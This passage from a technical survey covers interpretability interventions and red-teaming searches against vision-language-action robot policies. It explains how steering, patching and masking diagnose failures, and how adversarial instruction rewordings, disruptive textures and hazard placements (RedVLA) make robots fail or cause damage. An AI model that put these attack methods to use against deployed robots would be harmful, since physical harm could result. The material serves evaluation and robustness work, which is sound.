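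The parts of a condition also need separate tests, because their effects don't simply add up. In the driving scenes, a model's failure rates for an obstruction and for a traffic cone suggested a 39.7% failure rate with both present, but the actual rate was 5.7%. For the missed bowl, a tester who suspects a combination of camera angle and bowl position should run the task with only the camera moved, only the bowl moved, and both moved.

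## Testing whether an explained feature drives behaviour

Rogers and colleagues found that feature 480 becomes active in OpenVLA when the hand reaches a moka pot and the grasp stalls. The feature may cause the stall, or it may respond to the sight of a hand stopped beside a pot. An awkwardly turned handle could also both activate the feature and spoil the grasp. The feature and the failure would appear together in all three cases, so more recordings of them together won't show which explanation is right. A tester has to change something inside the policy or in the picture and see whether the behaviour changes too.

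### Three interventions and their controls

Steering adds a chosen direction u to an activation h while the policy runs:

h′ = h + α·u.

Ahmed and colleagues pushed OpenVLA's arm along named directions by clamping, which is steering with α chosen at every step to hold a feature at a fixed strength. Clamping a feature at zero removes it. Pushing a feature up tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Removal is usually the more relevant test for a failure, since the tester wants to know whether the failure goes away.

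A large enough push to a layer's activations will disturb any policy, so testers compare the result with a push of the same length in a random direction. This is a weak control because, in a layer with 1,024 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the policy uses, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. A stricter control is to push along an unrelated feature at the same strength, or to apply an edit computed for a different task.

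Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A tester might save activations from an episode in which the gripper grasps the bowl, then copy them into one layer during an episode in which it misses. If the gripper now grasps the bowl, the copied activations carried something that affects the grasp. The test is most informative when the two runs differ in only one respect.

Masking needs no access to the network's internals. The tester paints over part of the camera image, such as a bowl, and runs the policy on the altered image. The natural control is to paint over an irrelevant patch of the same size.

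Removing a single feature often gives an ambiguous result. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang removed one feature at a time from five policies. The success rate didn't change in 92% of the tests on OpenVLA-OFT and 54% of those on π0.5, probably because other features carry the same information. But across most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more, so a collapse there, like those Jin and colleagues saw, is weak evidence about any one feature.

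### Steering speed, grasps and success

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon et al., 2025) was an early demonstration of steering in VLAs. According to Grant and colleagues, Häon and colleagues clamped individual neurons in OpenVLA and π0-FAST and changed how fast the arm moved and how high it lifted. They also worked with a real UR5 arm. Speed and height are easy to measure, but they don't explain why a grasp fails.

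Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to keep the push small. A linear probe reads some quantity y from the activation, and a controller then makes the smallest change that moves the reading to a target y*. If y = w·h + b, that change is

δ = (y* − y)·w / ‖w‖².

With w = (3, 4), a reading of 2 and a target of 7, δ is 5·(3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and raises the reading by the required 5. On π0.5, this method changed both the arm's grasp and its choice of object. However, the reversed probes that Ahmed and colleagues found in π0.5 suggest that a reading can reach its target without the behaviour changing to match.

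COAST (contrastive conceptor activation steering), a method by Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), deals with failure most directly. A conceptor is a soft filter that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is strong and shrinks the rest. COAST compares the hidden states of successful and failed episodes, then pushes one layer's activations toward the directions typical of success. Grant and colleagues report that this raised success on the requested task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5.

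An improvement without retraining suggests that some failures don't come from a missing skill. But it doesn't identify what went wrong, because a push toward typical successes could make up for a fault elsewhere. The contrast between successes and failures could also pick up the differences in task and timing that mislead failure probes.

### Copying one task into another scene

Grant and colleagues' main experiment tests whether a policy's late activations represent a goal or a path through space. They recorded π0.5's activations during task A, then ran it on task B in a different scene. At every step, they replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 movement positions, with those from A. If the activations from A represent the goal "pick up the cup", the arm should reach the cup wherever it stands in the new scene. If they represent a path, the arm should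 repeat its path from A.

π0.5 repeated the path. Its movements were closer to A than to B in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed B in only 2.6%. The other policies gave weaker results, partly because many of their movements were about equally close to both.

| Policy | Closer to A, near-ties left out (%) | Closer to A, everything counted (%) | Success at B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
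| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 (by hand velocity) | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Disruption alone doesn't explain the result for π0.5. Injecting random vectors of the same length produced movements closer to A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The injected task replaced the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. This happened in none of the 49 trials without injection and in one of the 48 with random vectors. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording. With injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on air or on whatever block was there.

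Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move. The first claim should be narrower. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, so overwriting every movement position there leaves the output step with almost no information from the current scene, and the arm could hardly do anything except repeat the recording. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the recorded starting noise, which removes most of the remaining variation.

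The experiment shows that the activations at this depth hold a fully specified movement rather than a goal such as "the toy, wherever it is". It doesn't show that the policy normally ignores where things are, because without injection the same real arm reached for the moved object in its new place. The better evidence for memorised locations comes from behavioural tests by Zhou and colleagues, who moved objects in simulation and saw unaltered policies reach for the old spot.

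Partial injection is more informative, since the current scene still contributes. With 25% recorded and 75% live activations, 4 of 35 episodes followed A, but successes at B fell from 34 to 19. With equal shares, 34 of 35 followed A. The recorded activations therefore shift the robot's path gradually instead of switching the policy to a stored program. The measure of following A is also lenient, since 87% of episodes still met it when the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded steps.

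Grant and colleagues found that injecting into the action expert sent the arm straight to the wrong place, while injecting into the vision-language backbone mostly made it stall. They suggest using this difference to diagnose real failures, attributing the first kind to the expert and the second to the backbone. This gives a reasonable first guess, but the arm would also go straight to the wrong place if the image encoder got the bowl's location wrong.

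### Instructions that a policy encodes but does not follow

Language seems to matter to these policies mainly when the task isn't clear from the image. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 100% to 96% on the Object suite, but from 98% to 12% on the Goal suite. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that always did the same task would score about 10%. π0.5 depended more on having an instruction, falling from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal. But when instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

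Grant and colleagues report that a linear probe on the late layers could still identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. They conclude that every policy encodes the instruction but uses it only when the scene leaves the goal open. The success rates support the claim about when policies use the instruction. The probe is weaker evidence that they encode it, because the kinds of prompt include a normal instruction, an empty one and a negated one, which a probe could tell apart by length or by the word "don't". Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that π0.5 represents what "don't" means. The detailed results also list this test only for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, they list task identification instead, and the camera image alone might reveal the task.

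A later experiment in the same study is much stronger. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then edited the activations at those word positions to restore the missing goal. On the Goal suite, they made this edit at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone.

| Input to π0.5 | Chosen task completed, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler words only | 12 |
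| Filler, with activations copied from the real instruction | 137 |
| Filler, plus one direction for the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler, plus a random direction of equal length | 6 |
| Filler, plus the edit for another task | 2 |

A single direction was therefore enough to select the goal most of the time. The control with another task's edit rules out the possibility that any meaningful edit would have worked. Such edits also worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5.

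The patches didn't work on OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 8 of 30 episodes with the patch and 6 of 30 with filler alone. It completed all 30 with the real instruction, so it was clearly using the words somewhere. A failed patch is poor evidence that a policy doesn't use the information, because the tester may have patched the wrong place or used the wrong form of edit.

### What averaging over tokens destroys

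Interventions can also fail because of the tool used to make them. Grant and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions while the policies ran. One set of SAEs reconstructed each token's activation separately. The other reconstructed the average activation over the movement tokens and inserted that reconstruction at every position.

| Policy | No SAE (%) | Separate tokens (%) | Averaged tokens (%) |
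|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, action part | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

In π0.5, each of the 50 positions represents a different moment in the upcoming movement. Averaging across positions gives them all the same vector, so the approach and the grasp become indistinguishable, but the reconstruction error was still small.

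Three of the five policies tolerated averaging. For OpenVLA-OFT, the collapse also disappeared when the researchers wrote the reconstruction back as a change to the activation instead of replacing the activation. But a policy whose movements survive averaging can still lose its instruction. When the researchers passed X-VLA's language activations through an SAE before restoring the goal, the edit succeeded in 54 of 90 episodes with separate tokens and in 2 of 90 with averaged ones.

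To test one feature, it is safer to change only that feature's contribution and leave the rest of the activation as it was:

h′ = h + (new strength − old strength)·u.

This avoids the reconstruction error that stopped OpenVLA from working in the tests by Jin and colleagues.

### Where the words reach the arm

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching to find the layers where wording affects movement in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's Long suite and changed only the instruction, in five ways: a synonym, a more general word, a reversed direction ("left" for "right"), an object absent from the scene, or no text at all. They then restored the original activation at one layer of the action expert and measured the change in the error of the predicted movement:

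effect = error with the layer restored − error with the changed instruction.

Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they did it only for selected layers. For the full set they used a cheaper approximation, attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the error:

effect ≈ (h_original − h_changed) · ∇error.

By this estimate, reversed directions had the largest effect in the early layers of both policies. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, which is consistent with a policy whose behaviour depends little on which object the instruction names.

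The approximation was reliable for only one of the two policies. Its correlation with exact patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, its estimates had the opposite sign to the exact results at some layers. Exact patching is therefore the better choice for finding the layer behind a failure in π0.5.

Wulff and Cangelosi never let the policies run, and they measured every error against the original demonstration. If "left" in an instruction was changed to "right", a policy that correctly went right would therefore show a large error. They point out that their results show where language influences the movement, but not whether the policy understood the language. The direction test used only instructions that contain a direction, so part of its larger effect may come from those tasks.

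In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did run the policies. Attention lets one token position draw on others, and they blocked it between chosen groups of tokens. The table gives π0.5's success rates over 200 episodes per suite.

| Blocked connection | Long (%) | Goal (%) | Spatial (%) | Object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Movements can't draw on text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
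| Movements can't draw on images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Images and words can't draw on each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| No exchange, and movements can't draw on text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies on a route from images to movements, which limits the role of language. The Goal column suggests, more specifically, that the instruction reaches the arm through the image positions, after images and text have mixed. Cutting the movements off from the text did not reduce success, but stopping images and text from mixing reduced it to about what a policy would score by doing the same task every time.

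This could also explain why Grant and colleagues' goal edits to π0.5's word positions worked at layers 2 and 5, while a pilot at layers 9 and 13 found no effect. By layer 9, the instruction may already have moved into the image positions. The link is tentative because the two groups tested different copies of π0.5.

OpenVLA's success rate, by contrast, fell to zero on every suite when its movements couldn't use the prompt, but blocking only the newline token lowered it by an average of 0.4 points. Controls like this one show that the collapse depends on which connection the tester cuts.

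### Painting over parts of the picture

In the masking tests, Shi and colleagues covered the target object, the gripper, the whole robot or the background with either the surrounding colour or solid black. The table shows success averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Masked region | π0.5 (%) | OpenVLA (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 69.5 | 96.2 |
| Target, background colour | 10.2 | 21.8 | 36.0 |
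| Target, black | 40.8 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| Gripper, background colour | 33.7 | 17.2 | 93.1 |
| Gripper, black | 79.9 | 60.8 | 94.6 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 30.4 | 0.1 | 77.9 |
| Background, black | 61.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 |

How a region is painted over matters as much as which region is chosen. When the gripper was painted black, its outline was still visible, and π0.5 did nearly as well as with the normal image. When the gripper was painted to blend into the background, π0.5's success rate dropped to 33.7%. π0.5 therefore seems to rely more on the gripper's position than on its appearance. OpenVLA-OFT hardly depended on the gripper being visible.

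X-VLA still succeeded in 94.2% of Object episodes when the target was painted in the background colour, compared with 98.6% normally. It may have memorised the objects' positions, or the paint may have left traces of the target visible. Moving the painted target would distinguish the two explanations, because a policy that had memorised the positions would reach for the old one.

The masks of the robot, the target and the background differ greatly in size, and the tests didn't include a patch of equal size placed elsewhere in the image. Part of each drop in performance could therefore come from the policy seeing an unfamiliar image. The fairest comparisons are between tests that painted the same region in different ways.

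### Diagnosing an ignored instruction

Suppose a policy has learned to put alphabet soup in a basket. It is then asked for the tomato sauce in the same scene, but the arm picks up the soup. The policy could have failed to process the instruction, to represent which can was requested, or to use that representation when choosing an action.

Before any work on the model's internals, the tester removes the soup to make sure the arm can pick up the sauce from that spot, and runs the scene without an instruction to see whether the words make any difference. The tester also needs to record where the arm goes. Shi and colleagues edited seven instructions and reported only success rates. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered the rate from 75% to 30%, while changing the colour given for a mug in one task and "butter" to "milk" in another had little effect. The drop shows that some words matter, but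 not whether the arm went for the frying pan or moved without a clear target.

For patching, the tester needs a run in which the sauce is in the same place and the policy does take it, perhaps because the soup is missing. The result of the patch should then differ depending on which of the three faults is present.

| Test | Fault in reading | Fault in representing | Fault in using |
|---|---|---|---|
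| Probe the later word positions for the requested object | Fails | Works | Works |
| Probe the image positions for the requested object's location | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Copy the word positions from the sauce run | Arm takes sauce | Arm takes soup | Arm takes soup |
| Copy the image positions as well | Arm takes sauce | Arm takes sauce | Arm takes soup |
| Copy early layers of the action expert | Arm takes sauce | Arm takes sauce | Arm takes sauce |

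The probes have to work on new wordings, because otherwise they may only recognise a familiar sentence. Activations at the word positions should be copied at an early layer, before information about the instruction moves to other positions. Copying the last layers of the action expert would send the arm to the sauce whatever the fault, so it cannot help with this diagnosis.

The soup is also missing from the sauce run, and copying the image positions would transfer that difference too. As a control, the tester can copy the same positions from a run with no soup and no instruction. If the arm takes the sauce just as often, the original patch transferred information about the soup's absence rather than the request.

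OpenVLA-OFT did take the soup in the tests by Fei and colleagues. It follows instructions on the Goal suite, so it can read at least some of them, which makes a fault in representing or using the instruction more likely. Telling those two faults apart is difficult because this policy has no separate action expert, and the goal edit failed on it. Grant and colleagues' successful edits on other policies also supplied a goal where none was present, which is easier than overriding a competing instruction, as the soup case requires.

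### From moving the arm to explaining a failure

Large interventions can put a policy in states that it never reaches by itself. Grant and colleagues measured how far their injected activations lay from natural ones. They fitted the natural range on six tasks and took the injected activations from four others. At layer 16 of π0.5's action expert, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for held-out natural ones. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural activations. Part of this gap came from the difference in tasks, since including the source tasks in the fit changed the distances to 32.9 and 20.0 and put 9.1% of injected activations within the range. The researchers point out that random vectors lie at least as far away but don't steer the arm. This is good evidence that distance alone doesn't explain the steering, but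 behaviour produced in such a state may still never occur in normal use.

The attention tests show more clearly how a single intervention can lead a tester to the wrong conclusion. On the Long suite, preventing π0.5 from mixing image and text information reduced success from 93.5% to zero. Also cutting the action expert off from the text removed still more information, yet success rose to 71.5%. The drop to zero therefore can't mean that the task requires the instruction. Text that had never mixed with the images probably disrupted the action expert.

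Even a small, well-controlled change to a feature's activation shows only that the feature can affect the arm's movement. Raising feature 480 might make OpenVLA stall beside a pot, even if its natural stalls come from misjudging the handle. To connect the feature with those natural failures, a tester has to start from them.

Using the simulator states that Rogers and colleagues saved, the tester can restart failed episodes shortly before feature 480 rises and hold it at the level it has in successful episodes, which disturbs the policy less than setting it to zero. In a second set of restarts, the tester changes an unrelated feature by the same amount. If 13 of 20 restarts succeed in the first set and 4 of 20 in the second, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred tries, so the feature probably contributes to the stall. If 13 restarts succeed in both sets, any disturbance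 may be enough to free the arm.

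## Searching for scenes and instructions that cause failure

Restarting saved episodes helps explain failures a tester has already recorded. To find new ones, software has to propose scenes or instructions, run the policy on them, and use the results to decide what to try next. Most of these searches use only the policy's outcomes and movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the policy's activations.

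### Keeping the task fair

A search starts from a list of things it may change, such as the bowl's position and the camera angle. Let θ be one choice of values for everything on the list. The failure rate P(θ) is the share of episodes that fail when the robot attempts the task many times in that scene. The aim is to find many different scenes where P(θ) is high.

If a search has no constraints, the easiest way to make the robot fail is to point its camera at a wall. The search therefore has to keep the task possible and its meaning unchanged. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl has to stay next to the plate.

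Some searches check that the task is possible by favouring scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeds. A single success proves this, but the rule discards the most consistent failures. OpenVLA never succeeded on the Goal suite after Zhou and colleagues moved the target object, so the search would miss that problem. In the bowl example, the policy misses 17 times out of 20, so a search that made four attempts would discard the scene about half the time. A scripted controller given the position of every object would be a better check. If it can complete the task, the scene is a fair test however badly the policy does.

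The number of episodes limits how many scenes a search can test. Zhao and colleagues gave each search 3,200 simulated episodes, which would take 160 hours on a real arm at three minutes each. At four episodes per scene, 3,200 episodes cover 800 scenes. Their scenes have 25 adjustable numbers, and testing every combination of just two values for each would take 33.5 million scenes.

### Rewording the instruction

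Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, introduced a search over wordings called ERT. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task label, and writes instructions meant to be hard for the robot. The robot tries them, and the ones that fail go into the next request as examples. To keep the wordings varied, GPT-4o writes five sets each time and the software keeps the most diverse set. The search tries to minimise

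R(c₁) + … + R(c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N),

where R is the robot's success rate on an instruction and Div measures how much the instructions differ.

On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, a small policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions and 53% of the time with ERT's. Asking GPT-4o to rephrase the originals lowered the success rate to 66.9%, so well over half of the drop occurred without any search. On another benchmark, RLBench, success fell from 79% to 3% before ERT had used any feedback from failures. Karnik and colleagues suspect that RLBench's training instructions, which follow fixed templates, did not prepare the policy for ordinary language. The instructions that ERT found using 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of a different policy, GR-1, so the two policies share some weaknesses.

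ERT relies on GPT-4o to keep the instructions fair. For example, "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" is a reasonable instruction for opening a drawer if the scene has one handle, but ambiguous if it has two.

Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, wanted more control over the kinds of wording. Their method, Q-DIG, is a quality diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each cell of a grid. Its grid has eight cells, one for each style of instruction, such as slang, rare words, added adverbs or needless step-by-step detail. GPT-4o rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style, the robot tries it several times, and GPT-4o judges which style the result really has. The new instruction replaces the one in that cell if it has a higher value of

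J = s·(1 − s),

where s is the robot's success rate. J is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

On LIBERO's Goal suite, Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells, compared with 33% for ERT and 36% for plain rephrasing. The comparison favours Q-DIG because only its prompts specify these styles. The three sets of instructions were about equally diverse by a measure of shared word sequences. Forty people ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most human-like, with an average rank of 1.67, against 2.10 for rephrasing and 2.24 for ERT. Their direct ratings, however, showed no significant difference between Q-DIG and rephrasing. Some of the wordings are still strange, such as "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

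The new wordings can also be paired with existing demonstrations to make training data. After such training, OpenVLA-OFT's success on unseen Q-DIG instructions rose from 63.9% to 88.9%. Over all the wordings tested, though, its average rose from 76.9% to 82.1% with Q-DIG's instructions and to 87.3% with ERT's. For π0.5, all three sources of wording worked about equally well. In the SimplerEnv simulator, rephrasing worked best, raising OpenVLA-OFT's success from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 52.2% for Q-DIG. Training on varied wording clearly helps, but these results give little evidence that filling more style cells makes better training data.

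A robot model told to push a Coke can in one of Q-DIG's wordings succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts in simulation and 0 of 10 on a real arm. With the original wording, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on the real arm. Training the model on other Q-DIG wordings raised its real-arm success with the failed wording from 0 to 7 of 10.

*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on reinforcement learning, in which the model that writes instructions earns a reward when the robot fails. Rewarding failure alone can teach that model to repeat the few kinds of instruction that work, so the method also takes diversity into account.

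The choice of tasks matters for all these searches. Srikanth and colleagues avoided the Spatial suite because the policies solved its tasks from the images alone. Testing thousands of instruction wordings on those tasks could mostly show that the policy ignored the instructions.

### Learning where a policy fails

A search over scenes can run fewer episodes by predicting their outcomes. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) does this with a surrogate, a small model that predicts failure from an object's type, position and orientation. The robot has to pick up one of seven objects in SimplerEnv. At first, the software generates random candidate scenes and runs the one farthest from those already tested. Once the tests include both a success and a failure, the software trains the surrogate, then retrains it after every test.

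One version of the method runs the most unusual candidate for which the surrogate predicts failure. Another gives each candidate the score

α·p + (1 − α)·d,

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the distance to the nearest tested scene, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α grows with the number of tests, up to 0.85. Suppose one candidate resembles earlier failures (p = 0.9, d = 0.2) and another lies in unexplored territory (p = 0.3, d = 0.7). At test 40 of 200, α is 0.2 and the scores are 0.34 and 0.62, so the software explores. At test 160, α is 0.8 and the scores are 0.76 and 0.38, so it goes for the likely failure.

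The table gives the share of 200 tests that failed, averaged over ten runs. EO-1 is another VLA.

| Policy | Random scenes (%) | Spread-out scenes, no surrogate (%) | Best search with surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

For GR00T-N1.6, that means about 131 failures instead of 71. Spreading the scenes out hardly helped by itself, so the surrogate accounts for nearly all of the gain. The last column makes the method look slightly better than it is because it shows the best of four guided versions for each policy. Kanwal and colleagues also describe the result as a drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the rate fell because the search chose harder scenes, not because the policy got worse.

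Finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more failure modes. If a policy can't lift a spoon, a surrogate could keep proposing scenes with spoons. Testing GR00T-N1.6 with a surrogate found 84% more failures than random testing, but the share of position bins containing failures rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. A simple surrogate is at least readable. A decision tree might contain a branch such as "spoon, near the left edge", which a tester can check directly.

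Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, search a learned map of scenes. They record some successful and failed episodes, then train a network to turn each scene's image and description into 512 numbers. For two episodes at distance d on this map, the training loss is

d if the outcomes match, and max(0, m − d) if they differ,

where m is the desired separation. Training therefore pulls failures together and pushes them away from successes. A second network learns by reinforcement to move toward failures on the map. It doesn't run the robot while learning. Each point it proposes receives the outcome of the nearest recorded episode, and the reward for a failure shrinks with distance from the recorded data.

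Sagar and colleagues report that RoboMD finds up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than vision-language models do. RoboMD can also rank untested variations, such as a cube in a new colour, but until someone runs those scenes, the ranking is a guess based on similar ones. Its map of scenes comes from image and text encoders that are separate from the policy, so it may place two scenes close together that the policy represents quite differently.

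Searches can also vary object shapes, as Geometric Red-Teaming does, or edit the camera images, as Predictive Red Teaming does. *DMT-Attack* (2026) searches for surface textures that disrupt a policy. Its textures caused failure in 57.9% of the episodes that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT would otherwise complete, compared with 19.7% for random natural textures. The test used starting positions that weren't used to choose the textures.

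### Searching for physical harm

A policy can finish its task and still do damage on the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such cases by adding one object, such as a hazardous or fragile item, to a LIBERO scene without changing the instruction. It counts immediate violations, violations that build up through repetition, and sequences in which one event makes a later one dangerous.

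The software first watches normal episodes to find where the hand travels, grasps or moves back and forth, and places the object there. If the policy doesn't cause the intended violation, the software finds the point x where the hand came closest to the object's position p, and moves the object toward it by 1 cm:

p′ = p + 0.01·(x − p)/‖x − p‖.

If an object is at (0.30, 0.10) and the closest point is (0.33, 0.14), in metres, the object's new position is (0.306, 0.108). For violations that involve grasping, x is the point where the gripper closed nearest to the object. The search repeats this update up to ten times and uses only the arm's path, not the policy's internals.

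The attack's reported success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. These figures probably count a scene as a success as soon as the search triggers the violation. When Zhang and colleagues reran the scenes tuned on π0.5, the same policy caused the violation in 59.3% of single attempts, and 87.7% of scenes produced at least one violation in five attempts. The 59.3% figure is more useful to a red team because it is closer to how often the harm would recur.

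Much of the effect comes from the initial placement. Before tuning, single attempts led to violations in 38.7% to 57.0% of cases, depending on the policy. Tuning raised these rates by an average of 10.3 percentage points, including on policies that the search hadn't used.

More capable policies caused more violations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better may increase the risk. A simpler reason could be that a weak policy often fails before it gets near the hazard.

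The researchers argue that the task stays feasible because moving one added object leaves a safe solution available. This is plausible when a cup stands beside the arm's path, but less clear in some trials on a real Franka arm, where they put a knife on the object the robot had to pick up. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

Zhang and colleagues then used the unsafe episodes to train a guard, an activation probe that reads π0's internal features and can stop the arm. The guard reduced violations from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones, while normal success fell by 4 and 10 points, respectively. They did not use the probe to guide the search for unsafe episodes.

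### Using activations to spread the search

Q-DEG, Zhao and colleagues' method, uses activations to guide the search. It varies the positions of the objects, camera and light, the camera's orientation, and the colours of the table and reflections. A standard optimiser, CMA-ES, samples eight scenes at a time from a distribution around the normal scene, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the scenes that score well.

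Some proposed scenes contradict the instruction, for example by separating a bowl from the plate it should be next to. Another program repairs them by making the smallest change that restores the required arrangement. The policy then attempts each scene four times. The scene's score is the fraction of attempts that fail, but if all four fail, it scores zero because the scene may be impossible.

At the start of each attempt, the software records the activation from the last hidden layer before the policy outputs a movement. The scene's policy embedding is the average of these activations over the four attempts, and it has 1,024 numbers for π0.5 and 4,096 for OpenVLA-OFT. For π0.5, the software computes the embedding in a separate pass that starts from zeros instead of random noise, so that the noise doesn't give identical scenes different embeddings.

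A grid in 1,024 dimensions would have far too many cells, so Zhao and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and keep the top two. Each scene becomes a point on a plane, which they divide into a grid of 100 × 100 cells that serves as the archive.

The optimiser receives the score

P − t − r,

where P is the measured failure rate, t is a threshold for the scene's cell and r is the squared size of any repair. Every threshold starts at zero and rises slowly as a cell fills with failures:

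t′ = 0.9·t + 0.1·max(P, t).

Suppose the search keeps finding scenes with a failure rate of 0.75 in one cell. The first four raise the cell's threshold to 0.075, 0.143, 0.203 and then 0.258. A scene's score is its failure rate minus the threshold, so a fifth scene would score only 0.492. A scene with a failure rate of 0.5 in an empty cell would score 0.5, so the search moves on even though the old cell contains worse failures. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from a high-failure scene in the archive.

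Policy embeddings have an advantage over a list of scene settings. If the policy doesn't react to the colour of the table, scenes with a hundred different table colours should have nearly the same embedding, and the search gains little by trying them all. However, the last layers may reflect movement more than the scene. Grant and colleagues found that late activations in π0.5's action expert hold a fully specified movement. The embeddings may therefore mostly group scenes by the first movement the policy plans, which would still be useful but would do little to explain why the policy fails later.

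The two components capture only about half of the variance in the embeddings, so scenes that the policy represents quite differently can share a cell. The components also have no labels, so when a red team sees failures cluster in one corner of the map, someone has to look through the scenes there and guess what they have in common.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the normal scene and with CMA-ES searching only for failure. All three found hundreds of scenes in which the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied according to DINOv2, an image encoder not used in the search. For π0.5, Q-DEG also found the most scenes with mixed outcomes. Sampling from the full range of settings worked badly on the weaker policies. For π0-FAST, it found no scenes with mixed outcomes because the changes were so large that the policy consistently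 failed.

Some of the scenes qualify by chance. π0.5 succeeds in 98.4% of normal episodes, so it would fail at least once in four attempts on about 6% of unchanged scenes, or about 50 out of 800.

The comparison doesn't show whether the activations themselves made the difference, because CMA-ES alone also lacks the archive, the thresholds and the restarts from stored scenes. Zhao and colleagues would need to run the same search with a map based on scene settings or ordinary image embeddings to isolate the contribution of the activations. Their experiment shows that activations can guide a useful search, which is more than earlier methods had shown, but not that they guide it better than simpler measures would.

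### Training on the failures that Q-DEG found

Every qualifying scene includes at least one successful episode, so the policy can learn from its own best attempts. Zhao and colleagues took the shortest successful episode from each scene, added 10% of the original training data, and retrained the policy. They did the same for the other two searches and held out 20% of each search's scenes for testing. The table shows success rates on the normal tasks and on each set of test scenes.

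| Policy | Test scenes | Before (%) | Trained on random scenes (%) | Trained on CMA-ES scenes (%) | Trained on Q-DEG scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Normal | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| π0-FAST | Random | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
| π0-FAST | CMA-ES | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| π0-FAST | Q-DEG | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
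| OpenVLA-OFT | Random | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | CMA-ES | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Q-DEG | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
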